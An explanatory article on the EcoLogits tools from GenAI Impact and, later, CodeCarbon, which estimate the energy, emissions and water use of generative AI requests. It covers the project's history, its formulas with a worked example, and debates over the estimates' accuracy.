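# GenAI Impact and EcoLogits: estimating the environmental footprint of generative AI

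## The association, its tools and their releases

EcoLogits is a set of free, open-source tools that estimate the energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and other environmental impacts of requests to generative AI models. GenAI Impact, a French non-profit, released the first version in 2024. Since early 2026 EcoLogits has been part of CodeCarbon, another French non-profit, whose original tool measures the energy that programs use on hardware the user controls.

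### Why remote models need estimates

The generative models behind chatbots read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Inference means running the trained model to answer a request. The electricity this uses is measured in watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. Greenhouse gas emissions are usually measured in gCO2eq, the grams of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much as the gases emitted.

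Public discussion of AI's footprint began with training, a single large event that is easier to picture than inference, which happens every time someone sends a prompt. In *EcoLogits*, Rincé and Banse (2025) cite company figures that put inference's share of the total at 33% for Meta, 60% for Google and 80–90% for Amazon Web Services. Even the lowest of these is too large to leave out of an account of AI's footprint.

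Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can measure its electricity use. According to its GitHub page, the CodeCarbon library tracks the power draw of the processor, graphics chips and memory while a program runs, then uses the carbon intensity of the regional electricity grid to estimate emissions. This works for an open model, one whose maker publishes its size and weights (the parameters themselves), if the user's computer is big enough to hold it.

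Most software instead reaches the best-known models through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model that someone else runs. The caller gets a reply, its token count and the time it took to arrive, but can't measure the electricity used because the meter is in the provider's data center. If the model is closed, its maker also keeps its size and hardware secret, and the caller can't know how many other requests shared the same server.

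EcoLogits estimates the environmental impacts of an API call from the model's name, the tokens and the delay, all of which are available to the caller. It uses life cycle assessment, a standard method for adding up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal, but covers only part of that cycle. According to Rincé and Banse, it was the first Python library to apply this method to API calls. They acknowledge that for closed models they have to make "educated guesses" about the number of parameters and the hardware in use.

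### From a white paper to an association

The idea can be traced to Data For Good, a French association founded in 2014. Its volunteers, who numbered more than 4,000 by 2023, lend their technical skills to charities and other public-interest projects. Between January and June 2023, several dozen volunteers wrote the association's *Les grands défis de l'IA générative* (2023), a white paper on the major challenges of generative AI. Its fourth chapter covers the environment.

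That chapter contains an estimate for ChatGPT that resembles an early version of the later tool. The volunteers started with 3.96 Wh per request, a figure derived from a study of BLOOM, an open model about as large as OpenAI's GPT-3. They multiplied it by outside analysts' assumption of 13 million daily users making 15 requests each, which came to about 23 billion watt-hours a month. They then added 10% for cooling and other data center overheads and applied the world average electricity mix, which gave 9,867 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Adding a month's share of the emissions from manufacturing the servers brought the total for January 2023 to 10,113 tonnes. An earlier study had estimated the emissions from training GPT-3 at 552 tonnes.

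The volunteers offered the result as an order of magnitude. The BLOOM server had handled 558 requests an hour, against millions for ChatGPT. A busier server spreads its energy use over more requests, so 3.96 Wh per request was probably too high. For newer models, the volunteers had even less data. The white paper repeats two rumored sizes for GPT-4, 1,760 billion and 170,000 billion parameters, which differ by a factor of almost a hundred.

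Data For Good concluded from this that the field lacked methods as well as data. The white paper urged data scientists to measure inference as well as training, and pointed to the work of Boavizta. This group assesses digital services "bottom-up", by adding up the life cycle impacts of the equipment they run on.

Some of the same people then built EcoLogits. The white paper's credits include Samuel Rincé, at the time lead data scientist at Alygne; Caroline Jean-Pierre, an independent consultant; and Valentin Defour, a data scientist. Rincé became president and co-founder of GenAI Impact, according to his ai-PULSE conference profile, *Samuel Rincé*. Jean-Pierre also appears as a co-founder in an interview by Lucks (2025), *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*. Defour has presented the association's work in public, and in *Évaluation des impacts environnementaux de l’IA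 générative* he divides it into methods for estimating impacts, open-source tools, and raising awareness.

The founding date is uncertain. The July 2023 credits list Rincé's and Jean-Pierre's professional affiliations but not GenAI Impact, while the code repository dates from 2 February 2024, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms' *EcoLogits*. The association probably formed around that interval. It is also unclear whether Data For Good formally launched it or a few volunteers simply carried on after the white paper.

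Two people did most of the work on the code. Ecosyste.ms had counted 809 commits (saved changes to the code) by May 2026. Rincé made 533 of them and Adrien Banse, a doctoral student at UCLouvain in Belgium, made 173, which together is about seven in eight. Jean-Pierre, a co-founder, made 18, but this doesn't include any work outside the code. The EcoLogits home page lists Rincé, Banse, Defour, the sustainability manager Claire Saignol and the software engineer Vincent Duarte as significant contributors.

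The same page includes joint thanks to Data For Good and Boavizta for tools, best practices and expertise. EcoLogits takes its server manufacturing figures from BoaviztaAPI, a Boavizta tool. Rincé co-wrote the scientific paper on that tool and belongs to Boavizta's working group on AI. Two Boavizta members also reviewed the 2023 white paper. Data For Good's help is less visible in the software, where a single commit comes from one of its accounts. The association seems to have mattered more as the place where the people involved met and first worked on the problem.

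### The library, the calculator and the API

The Python library is for programmers who already send requests to a model from their own code. They install it with one command and only need to add one line to their program, `EcoLogits.init(providers=["openai"])`, before the first request. Each reply from the provider then includes an extra `impacts` field. `response.impacts.energy.value.mean` gives the estimated energy use in kilowatt-hours, and `response.impacts.gwp.value.mean` gives the estimated emissions in kilograms of CO2 equivalent ("gwp" stands for global warming potential). Two further fields cover the depletion of minerals and metals and the use of primary energy, which is energy as it occurs in nature, before conversion to electricity.

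EcoLogits computes its estimate from the details of the request and the reply. It measures nothing at the provider's end, so it can cover a provider without that provider's cooperation. According to its page on the Python Package Index, version 0.10.0 works with the client software of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

The EcoLogits Calculator requires no programming. Jean-Pierre told Lucks that the team published it after noticing interest from the general public. Users of the web page pick a model and a typical task, such as an email of 170 tokens or the code for an app at 15,000 tokens. They then get figures for energy, emissions and raw materials, along with everyday comparisons such as the distance an electric car could drive. A token estimator helps those who know only the length of the text they want, and a professional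 mode gives access to more settings.

The third tool, the EcoLogits API, lets software request estimates over the internet, so developers who do not use Python can include them in their products. According to Lucks, the association was looking for volunteers in mid-2025 to bring EcoLogits to Java. A client now exists for JavaScript, which is a different language. Duarte has used the API for a small display that shows the running energy, emissions and water use of a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. GenAI Impact still listed water estimates as planned in July 2025 and has since added them.

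The tools described so far estimate the footprint of generating text. GenAI Impact's *Understand Generative AI Environmental Footprint* describes the calculator as an estimator for language models. In 2025, Rincé and Banse listed "new modalities", meaning forms of output beyond text, among their plans. The release notes up to version 0.8.2 list no support for generating images or video, so a figure for a chat model may not apply to a generated film clip.

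### Releases

The same request can produce a different EcoLogits figure after an update, so the library version matters when quoting one. The table draws on the notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of EcoLogits* and omits releases that only fixed errors or added models.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | First release, for OpenAI, Mistral AI, Anthropic, Cohere and Hugging Face, with version 1.1 of the method |
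| 0.2.0 | Google models; results as ranges |
| 0.3.0 | Support for LiteLLM, a library that gives many providers a common interface |
| 0.4.0 | Support for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud; a choice of electricity mix |
| 0.5.0 | Warnings about providers' lack of transparency |
| 0.6.0 | Confidence intervals; warnings and errors attached to the results |
| 0.7.2 | Users can add models of their own |
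| 0.8.0 | Support for OpenTelemetry; Google's newer client software |

Over these releases, the maintainers became more open about what they do not know. A single number for a closed model suggests a precision that nobody outside the company can have, and version 0.2.0 replaced it with a low and a high value. Version 0.6.0 also accounted for the statistical uncertainty in the line that the team fits through energy measurements on open models. The calculator added minimum and maximum values later than the library, around July 2025, shortly after Jean-Pierre's interview with Lucks.

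EcoLogits 0.8.0 added support for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending data about a program's activity to monitoring systems. This lets a company view an application's estimated emissions on the same screen as its errors and response times, without writing separate code to collect the estimates.

Rincé and Banse submitted their peer-reviewed paper on EcoLogits to the *Journal of Open Source Software* on 24 September 2024, and the journal published it on 9 July 2025. Version 0.7.3 of the package added the citation, and 0.8.0 followed roughly a month later. The journal's reviewers examine research software and its documentation, so their approval is good evidence that the package works as described, but much weaker evidence that its estimate for any particular closed model is right.

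The project had reached version 0.9.1 by early 2026, and version 0.10.0 came out after the move to CodeCarbon. Ecosyste.ms listed 33 releases as of May 2026.

### The move to CodeCarbon

By mid-February 2026 the maintainers had removed GenAI Impact's name from the project in one commit. They rewrote the introduction, which had credited GenAI Impact with creating and actively maintaining EcoLogits, to describe EcoLogits as part of the CodeCarbon non-profit. They deleted the section about the association, listed Rincé and Banse in its place as the package's authors, and asked people who use the method to cite EcoLogits instead of GenAI Impact. They also relabeled the link to GenAI Impact's LinkedIn page as EcoLogits' own, without changing the address. The repository has since moved to CodeCarbon's GitHub account.

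The association's fate as a legal body is unknown. It may have merged with CodeCarbon, dissolved, or continued without its main project. The commit is consistent with all three and doesn't include a reason for the change. A plausible guess is that GenAI Impact was short of money and labor, since it was looking for both in the summer of 2025.

The two groups already had ties. Benoît Courty and Amine Saboni, both listed as CodeCarbon maintainers, are credited in the 2023 white paper alongside Rincé and Jean-Pierre. CodeCarbon's *Measure the environmental footprint of computing & AI* recommends the CodeCarbon library for computing on hardware the user controls, EcoLogits for calls to other companies' models, and both for software that combines the two.

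Volunteers do most of the maintenance, and sponsors contribute money, hosting or expertise. CodeCarbon lists separate sponsors for each tool. Resilio, Terra Cognita, Sopht, Avanade, Theodo and the French Ministry of Culture sponsor EcoLogits, while Data For Good, Clever Cloud, GitHub and Mozilla sponsor the CodeCarbon library.

The EcoLogits library is licensed under the Mozilla Public License 2.0, which allows commercial use but requires anyone who distributes altered versions of its files to publish the changes. The written methods are under a Creative Commons license, CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets others reuse and adapt them if they give credit and share any adaptations under the same terms. Anyone who thinks the maintainers have guessed a model's size wrongly can therefore change the number, rerun the calculation and publish the result.

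## How a request becomes an energy and emissions figure

OpenGateLLM's *Environmental footprint*, the documentation of a French government gateway to language models, lists the only five inputs needed to rerun an EcoLogits calculation: the model's total parameters, its active parameters, the number of tokens in the reply, the time the reply took, and the electricity mix where the server runs. The length of the prompt isn't an input. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to produce each token. A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token, while many large models use only a fraction of theirs.

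The result has two parts. Usage impacts come from the electricity that runs the hardware, and embodied impacts come from making the hardware. Moghaddam, Alipour and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Software Architecture Community*, write the sum as follows:

impact of a request = energy × emission factor of the electricity + share of the server's lifetime × embodied impact of the server

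Most of the calculation is for the energy term. Rincé and Banse describe the method in words, without constants. Haverford College's *Methodology*, which accompanies the college's tracker of AI use, gives the energy formulas with constants and credits them to EcoLogits. This version dates from mid-2026, and three of its formulas appear to contain misprints.

For example, suppose an open, dense model with 70 billion parameters writes a reply of 400 tokens, or roughly 300 English words.

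### From the size of the model to a number of GPUs

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the work of running a language model, and the model's parameters have to fit in their memory. The first formula estimates how much memory that takes:

memory in gigabytes = 1.2 × total parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, a figure also given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The factor of 1.2 allows for the model's other memory needs and brings the total to 168 GB.

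The method assumes GPUs with 80 GB each, the capacity of two widely used Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100. The example therefore needs at least three. Engineers commonly split a model across two, four or eight GPUs, so the count rounds up to the next power of two, which is four:

GPUs = 2^⌈log2 ⌈memory ÷ 80⌉⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. Haverford College prints the formula without the "2 to the power of", leaving only the exponent. That would put the 168 GB model on two GPUs, which have only 160 GB in total. The error grows with model size. For ChatGPT, Haverford guesses 900 billion total parameters, which need 2,160 GB. The printed formula gives five GPUs, with 400 GB in total, while the corrected one gives 32.

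Rounding to powers of two also makes the estimate jump at certain model sizes. A 66-billion-parameter model needs just under 160 GB and fits on two GPUs, so its estimate for the same reply is about half that of the 70-billion-parameter model. No real server would show such a sharp difference for four billion parameters, so comparisons between models on either side of a threshold need care.

The 20% margin may be too small for busy servers. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) cites work in which long texts and many simultaneous users raised memory needs to two or three times the size of the weights. The paper's own model stores weights at 8 bits by default, which halves their size, but adds GPUs only in blocks of eight. Under the EcoLogits formulas, 8-bit weights would put the example on two GPUs and halve its energy, while reserving a full server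 of eight would double it.

### Electricity for the GPUs

Batch size is the number of requests a server processes at the same time, and the server's energy use is divided among them. It matters because a GPU spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model serving one request generates about 14 tokens per second at the memory speed of an A100. If 64 requests run together, one pass through the weights can produce a token for each request.

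The energy formula has a term for this, with B as the batch size:

watt-hours per GPU = output tokens × (1.17 × 10⁻⁶ × e^(−0.0112 × B) × active parameters in billions + 4.05 × 10⁻⁵)

The EcoLogits team derives this relation from energy measurements on open models. According to Lucks, energy per token in those measurements rises linearly with the number of parameters. Rincé and Banse cite LLM-Perf, a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, as the source of the energy data for their 2025 paper. The batch size of 64 is an assumption about how providers run their servers.

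With those values, each GPU uses about 0.00008 Wh per token. Half of that comes from the constant at the end, which is the same for models of any size. Generating 400 tokens on four GPUs uses 0.13 Wh.

Haverford College prints the formula with the fixed constant outside the multiplication by tokens, so the constant is added once per reply. It almost certainly belongs inside, because the matching constant in the formula for generation time is inside, and an extra 0.00004 Wh per reply would be too small to be worth including. With the constant outside, the GPUs' energy use in the example falls from 0.13 to 0.06 Wh.

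The batch term is probably reliable only over a limited range of batch sizes. In this formula, raising the batch size from 1 to 64 lowers GPU energy per token by only a third. If fetching the weights is the main use of energy and 64 requests can share it, the reduction should be far larger. The formula therefore likely underestimates GPU energy when a user enters a very small batch size.

### Generation time and the rest of the server

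A server also contains ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment. The method assigns them a constant 1.2 kilowatts for a server with eight GPUs, so their energy depends on how long the reply takes. A second fitted line predicts that time:

seconds = output tokens × (6.78 × 10⁻⁴ × active parameters in billions + 3.12 × 10⁻⁴ × B + 1.94 × 10⁻²)

For the example, this comes to 0.087 seconds per token, or about 35 seconds in all. EcoLogits uses the shorter of this prediction and the time the caller observed. This makes sense because the observed time can include network or queueing delays, during which the server isn't working on the request.

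For large commercial models, the observed time will often be shorter than the time the line predicts. The line predicts about four tokens per second for a model with 300 billion active parameters, which is the size Haverford guesses for ChatGPT. For GPT-5.5, Haverford uses 65 tokens per second, a figure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The third misprint is in this calculation, where the page multiplies the number of tokens by the tokens per second instead of dividing to get the time.

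The request then gets its share of the server's remaining electricity:

watt-hours for the rest of the server = seconds × 1.2 × (GPUs used ÷ 8) ÷ B × 1000 ÷ 3600

The example request uses four of the server's eight GPUs and is one of 64 requests, so its share of the server's non-GPU energy is 0.09 Wh. Adding the GPU energy gives 0.22 Wh, or 1.70 times the GPU energy alone. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which estimates the footprint of developing language models, multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to cover the same kind of equipment, using a factor from the research group Epoch AI. The closeness of the two multiples depends on the predicted response time of 35 seconds. If the reply took 10 seconds, the multiple would be 1.20, because the non-GPU energy would fall while the GPU estimate stayed the same.

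### The data center's overhead

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 20% to the computers' energy use. With that PUE, the example comes to 0.26 Wh.

Real values differ by company and place. Haverford College uses Microsoft's regional averages of 1.16 to 1.28 and Google's site figures of 1.05 to 1.13. The values EcoLogits chose are in a public spreadsheet, GenAI Impact's *Supplemental material*, which also contains the guessed sizes of closed models. The spreadsheet opens with a warning that its data might not be accurate.

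Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most for the example:

| Assumption changed | Energy for 400 tokens |
|---|---|
| None (batch of 64, 4 GPUs, 35 seconds, PUE 1.2) | 0.26 Wh |
| Batch size of 32 | 0.38 Wh |
| Batch size of 128 | 0.18 Wh |
| 8-bit weights, on 2 GPUs | 0.13 Wh |
| All 8 GPUs of the server | 0.53 Wh |
| Reply arrives in 10 seconds | 0.19 Wh |
| PUE of 1.05 | 0.23 Wh |
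| PUE of 1.28 | 0.28 Wh |

PUE is the one assumption that companies publish figures for, but it has little effect on the result. The number of GPUs and the batch size have a large effect, and a caller can't see either. For open models of up to 70 billion parameters, the estimates have been compared directly with measurements. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, reports measured energy at a median of 0.9 times the EcoLogits estimate.

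### From electricity to environmental impacts

The emissions from a watt-hour depend on the power plants that supply it. Moghaddam and colleagues put the Danish grid at 173 gCO2eq per kilowatt-hour. CodeCarbon uses a world average of 475 when it has no data for a country. The example's 0.26 Wh would cause about 0.05 gCO2eq in Denmark and 0.12 gCO2eq at the world average.

Since callers seldom know which data center answered them, EcoLogits assumes a default location for each provider. *Quantifying the Relationship Between Clinical Safety and Environmental Impact in Therapeutic LLMs* (Safaei, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from EcoLogits 0.11.0 for several models per million output tokens. Dividing emissions, including the manufacturing share, by energy gives about 404 gCO2eq per kilowatt-hour for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 58 for another model in the same table. Most of that sevenfold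 gap must come from the assumed electricity, so a ranking of models by emissions partly reflects where EcoLogits assumes they run.

The current outputs are:

| Output | Unit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | kilowatt-hours | Electricity for the request, including data center overhead |
| Global warming potential | kilograms of CO2 equivalent | Greenhouse gas emissions |
| Abiotic depletion potential | kilograms of antimony equivalent | Use of metals and minerals, with the metal antimony as the yardstick |
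| Primary energy | megajoules | Energy taken from nature, such as the heat in coal or uranium |
| Water | liters | Water consumption |

EcoLogits estimates warming, metal and mineral use, and primary energy by multiplying a request's electricity use by a separate factor per kilowatt-hour for each impact. These factors depend on the electricity mix. Primary energy is larger than electricity use mainly because power plants lose much of their fuel's energy as heat. In April 2025, GenAI Impact's calculator, using an earlier version of the method, estimated that one request used 4.39 Wh of electricity and needed 44.9 kilojoules (12.5 Wh) of primary energy, nearly three times as much.

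Lower emissions don't always mean lower water consumption. The estimates that Safaei and colleagues list work out to 3.6 liters per kilowatt-hour for GPT-5.5 and 6.1 for the model with the very low emissions. At those rates, the 400-token example would consume between 0.9 and 1.6 milliliters. A grid with a lot of nuclear or hydroelectric power can combine low emissions with high water use. Rincé and Banse include several impact categories because a change that improves one can worsen another.

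The energy, emissions and water figures share most of their inputs, so if EcoLogits has the wrong size for a model, they will all be wrong in the same direction. Safaei and colleagues caution against reading them as independent measures.

### The share of manufacturing

The second term of the overall formula covers the hardware, based on Boavizta's figures. Rincé and Banse count the impacts of extracting raw materials, manufacturing and transport, then assign each request a share based on the fraction of the server's lifetime it uses.

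*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), an assessment of the speech model Moshi, also uses Boavizta's values, combining them with a report on GPU production from ADEME, the French environment agency. It spreads the manufacturing impact over four years but assumes that the hardware is in use only 60% of that time, so each hour of use accounts for two-thirds more of the impact than it would if the hardware were always in use.

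*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* estimates manufacturing emissions at 13 gCO2eq per GPU-hour over a four-year life, but describes this as a rough approximation because GPU makers don't disclose the data. In the example, four GPUs run for 35 seconds, or 0.039 GPU-hours in total. Each request in the batch of 64 therefore accounts for about 0.008 gCO2eq from manufacturing. That adds 17% to the emissions from electricity on the Danish grid and 6% on the world average. The percentage is higher in Denmark because its electricity is cleaner.

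Without the division by 64, the hardware would account for 0.5 gCO2eq, four times the emissions from electricity on the average grid. Moghaddam and colleagues' formula has no separate symbol for batch size, so the "share of the server's lifetime" has to include it.

Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of metal and mineral depletion than of warming, because those materials are largely in the machines. In the table from Safaei and colleagues, GPT-5.5's estimated energy use is about 60 times that of Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but its depletion of metals and minerals is only 39 times as high.

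### What the calculation leaves out

EcoLogits uses attributional life cycle assessment, under the international standard ISO 14044. This method assigns a product its share of existing impacts and doesn't try to predict how the world would change if people used the product more or less. Rincé and Banse exclude model training, data transfer over networks, the user's phone or computer, and hardware disposal. They attribute the last exclusion to a lack of data on how much electronic waste is collected and recycled.

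Leaving out training most affects how people can use the figures. A provider that trains a new model every few months can receive the same estimate per request as one that keeps an old model in service. Dividing training emissions among requests would require knowing the total and how many requests the model will answer before the provider retires it, and the public seldom knows either for closed models.

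Rincé and Banse also point to indirect and rebound effects, which no per-request formula can include. If a more efficient model halves the energy used for each reply and people respond by sending three times as many requests, total energy use rises by half.

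## How accurate the estimates are

*MÖVE* found that EcoLogits estimates come close to measured energy use for open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Nobody outside a provider can run the same check on a closed model. Critics of the estimates for closed models have objected to the measurements behind the formula, the guessed model sizes, and the choice to count only output tokens.

### The benchmark and the 2025 overestimate

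In 2025 a GitHub user, cleophass, told the EcoLogits team that its calculator gave up to 35.1 Wh for a request to OpenAI's GPT-4o with about 100 tokens of input and 300 of output. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) had estimated 0.42 Wh for a short prompt to the same model and 1.788 Wh for a long one, so the calculator's upper value was about 84 times the short-prompt estimate. Both methods start from how long a request runs, cleophass noted, but the paper's method also accounts for batch size and how heavily the GPUs are used.

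The team agreed that its method "might overshoot energy consumption". It attributed this mostly to its energy benchmark, whose conditions were far from those of a large commercial deployment, and announced a workshop that summer to update the method.

Another user, samber, wrote more harshly that the gap for GPT-4o "borders on misinformation". The lower figure in the press came from Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, which estimates about 0.3 Wh for a typical GPT-4o query. Banse replied that this study also depended on many assumptions, and that OpenAI had previously funded Epoch AI. A second maintainer objected that Epoch AI's calculation implied about 500 tokens per second, while API users were seeing 50 to 60.

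The objection about speed is weaker than it looks, because energy per token depends on the server's total output rather than the speed each user sees. A server answering 64 users at 50 tokens per second each produces 3,200 tokens per second. The maintainer still agreed that EcoLogits needed a benchmark with batching, and asked samber to help build one.

Batch size is the clearest addition in the current formulas. For example, Epoch AI's rough guess for GPT-4o's total size is 200 billion parameters. When a dense model of that size writes 300 tokens at the speed the formulas predict, the parts of the server other than the GPUs use 15.5 Wh if the server handles only that request. If 64 requests share the server, each request's share of the non-GPU energy is 0.27 Wh.

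The table compares the 2025 figure with the result of the current formulas, using the constants from Haverford College, 55 tokens per second and a PUE of 1.2. The two sizes are Epoch AI's central guess and the top of its range.

| GPT-4o, 300 output tokens | Energy |
|---|---|
| EcoLogits calculator in 2025, upper value | 35.1 Wh |
| Current formulas, 400 billion parameters | 1.6 Wh |
| Current formulas, 200 billion parameters | 0.5 Wh |
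| Jegham and colleagues, short prompt | 0.42 Wh |

Both recalculated values are based on every parameter being active. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4o most likely uses only some of its parameters for each token, which would lower both values further. Part of the drop may also come from a difference in assumed model size, since the 2025 calculator may have used a larger figure for GPT-4o. The library may now give a different result, because the constants date from mid-2026 and Rincé and Banse released version 0.12.0 on 26 November 2026.

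### Guessing the size of a closed model

Jean-Pierre told Lucks that the team applies the relation it finds in open models to closed ones, using leaks and estimates of development costs. The GitHub discussion *Incorrect parameter counts* shows how this works for particular models. In it, the user cleophas-dlg asked why EcoLogits listed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with fewer parameters than the older Claude 3 Sonnet.

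The team called its numbers "guesstimates". It started from a leak of GPT-4's architecture. GPT-4-turbo was supposedly a compressed GPT-4, so the team estimated how much smaller it was from the difference in price. It sized Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet by comparison with those two models. GPT-4o was cheaper than GPT-4-turbo, so the team again used price to estimate how much smaller it was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed about as well as GPT-4o on benchmarks, and the team assumed that Anthropic had shrunk its model in the same way as OpenAI.

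As a check, the team pointed to open models with similar performance, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion, which make the guesses plausible for their time. But each step depends on the one before, so an error in the leaked size of GPT-4 would carry over to the estimated sizes of Claude models. Price is also an uncertain guide to size, because a company can cut prices to win customers or because its servers have become more efficient.

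Others have guessed differently from similar evidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* uses price and speed to put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters, and warns that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Its guess for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the EcoLogits team had treated as comparable to GPT-4o, is about 400 billion. CLEER (September 2026) instead matches closed models to open ones whose energy use has been measured. This avoids estimating a parameter count but still requires judging which open model is a good match.

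GenAI Impact published these guesses in a spreadsheet so that anyone could inspect them, and linked it to a forum for reporting errors. The library also includes a catalogue of models that other software can read. Boavizta's *EcoLogitsGenAIExternalAPI*, which documents a component for modeling digital services, shows the entry for Claude Opus 4.5, with 670 billion total parameters, 134 billion active parameters, and a speed of 34.1 tokens per second.

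An error in the assumed model size affects both the estimated energy per GPU and the estimated number of GPUs. The figures below are for generating 400 tokens at 65 tokens per second, before accounting for the data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE). The first row uses Haverford College's guess at ChatGPT's size.

| Active parameters | Total parameters | GPUs | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 900 billion | 32 | 2.8 Wh |
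| 150 billion | 900 billion | 32 | 1.7 Wh |
| 300 billion | 450 billion | 16 | 1.4 Wh |
| 150 billion | 450 billion | 16 | 0.9 Wh |

Halving both guesses cuts the estimate by more than two-thirds. If Epoch AI is right that such guesses can easily be off by a factor of two, they alone can make an energy estimate for a closed model wrong by a factor of three.

Smaller errors can matter as much if they change the number of GPUs the model is estimated to need. With the catalogue's values for Claude Opus 4.5, including a PUE of 1.11, the estimate for a 400-token reply is about 2.0 Wh on 32 GPUs. If the model had 530 billion total parameters instead of 670 billion, it would fit on 16 GPUs and the estimate would be 1.0 Wh.

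Errors can also cancel out. The Boettiger Lab, which publishes carbon dashboards for its own language model servers, assumes that a commercial model has 1.5 trillion total parameters, 300 billion of them active, stored at 8 bits each. Haverford College assumes 900 billion total parameters at 16 bits each. Under the EcoLogits formulas, both sets of guesses lead to 32 GPUs and the same GPU energy.

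The ranges EcoLogits reports cover only some of this uncertainty. They reflect low and high guesses for a model's size and the statistical error in the fitted line. According to Ecosyste.ms, version 0.7.0 corrected how the library selected minimum and maximum values, so ranges from earlier versions may be less reliable.

The statistical error describes how far the measured models scatter around the line. It doesn't account for the differences between the test servers and a commercial provider's, which were the problem in 2025, or for the assumed batch size of 64. The true value for a closed model can therefore lie well outside the reported range.

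### Tokens the model reads

The EcoLogits formula counts the tokens in the reply but not those in the prompt. When the user RameezI raised this in *Energy Estimation Accuracy with Input Tokens*, the team answered that a typical request involves much more writing than reading, so the energy for reading is negligible. It acknowledged that this would not hold if someone gave the model a whole book and asked for a character's age.

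Such requests are common in some kinds of software. leokeba gave two examples in *Support for input tokens*. A program that classifies documents may send a long text and get back a single word. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program first looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, which can make the prompt many times longer than the reply.

*From Prompts to Power* (2025) supports the criticism with tests on cloud servers running vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users. In these tests, input and output length both strongly influenced energy demand.

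Reading a token usually takes less energy than writing one, because the model can process the tokens of a prompt together but must write its reply one token at a time. The ratio depends on the model, the server and the length of the text. The next table assumes, for illustration, that reading a token takes a tenth as much energy as writing one.

| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Energy compared with an output-only estimate |
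|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 100 | 300 | 1.03 times |
| Question about a book | 100,000 | 50 | about 200 times |
| Agent, 20 steps, rereading everything | 580,000 | 6,000 | about 11 times |
| Same agent, with stored context | 48,000 | 6,000 | 1.8 times |

The team's assumption holds for the short chat, but an estimate that counts only output tokens misses nearly all the energy used for the book. That estimate would still be far too low even if processing an input token took a hundredth as much energy as generating an output token.

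An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, for instance by opening files and running programs. Before each step, it receives the task's history. The agent in the table starts with 10,000 tokens of context, gains 2,000 at each further step and writes 300 tokens per step. If the server processes the full history every time, the agent reads almost 100 tokens for each one it writes. Many providers store the results of earlier processing so the model reads only what is new, which removes most of the error. The caller's software may report how many tokens came from storage, but the EcoLogits formula doesn't use that number.

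The Boettiger Lab also criticizes counting only output tokens, because its agents can read tens of thousands of tokens per request. The response time can't correct this error, because the estimate uses no more than the time predicted from the output, even if the model takes much longer to read a book.

For models that Jegham and colleagues tested, a rival calculator from Prismatic Labs instead uses the team's separate results for short, medium and long prompts, with a margin of 50% either way. For other models it gives a margin of 1,000%, which presumably means a factor of about ten, since energy use can't be negative.

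### Figures from companies and other researchers

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), which draws on Google data that outsiders lack, estimates that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 Wh, including idle machines and data center overhead. The paper describes its figures as one or two orders of magnitude below many existing estimates. It attributes the gap partly to the use of open models in public benchmarks, which are probably less efficient than the best available, and partly to the ability of large services to process prompts in batches.

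The revised EcoLogits formulas still give higher values than Google's figure of 0.24 Wh. Haverford College assumes that AI Mode, a conversational feature of Google's search engine, has 240 billion active parameters and 900 billion in total. With these numbers and a PUE of 1.09, the formulas give 2.5 Wh for a 400-token reply. For the shorter AI Overviews, Haverford assumes 100 billion active parameters and 300 billion in total, which gives 0.7 Wh for a reply of the same length. The formulas would match Google's figure only if replies were about 40 tokens long in AI Mode and 140 in AI Overviews.

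These are different products from the Gemini assistant, so the comparison can't show how large the remaining error is. A median prompt could also involve a small model and a short reply. samber wrote that published averages and medians come without information on the length of the request or the mix of small and large models, but still thought they pointed to an overestimate by a factor of about 100 in the 2025 method. The gap for AI Mode is now nearer to a factor of ten, and overly large guesses for Google's models could explain much of it.

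Multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh per prompt by the number of prompts could also give a total that is much too low, because a few long tasks may use far more energy.

Researchers at Microsoft reached a similar number without metering individual requests. *Energy Use of AI Inference* estimates a median of 0.34 Wh per query, with a range of 0.18 to 0.67 Wh, for models with more than 200 billion parameters. It calculates this from the number of tokens that a server with Nvidia H100 chips can produce under realistic workloads. It argues that public estimates "systematically overstate energy use" because they extrapolate from limited benchmarks and miss the efficiency of large deployments. In the version published in *Joule*, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues write more mildly that public estimates often overlook this efficiency.

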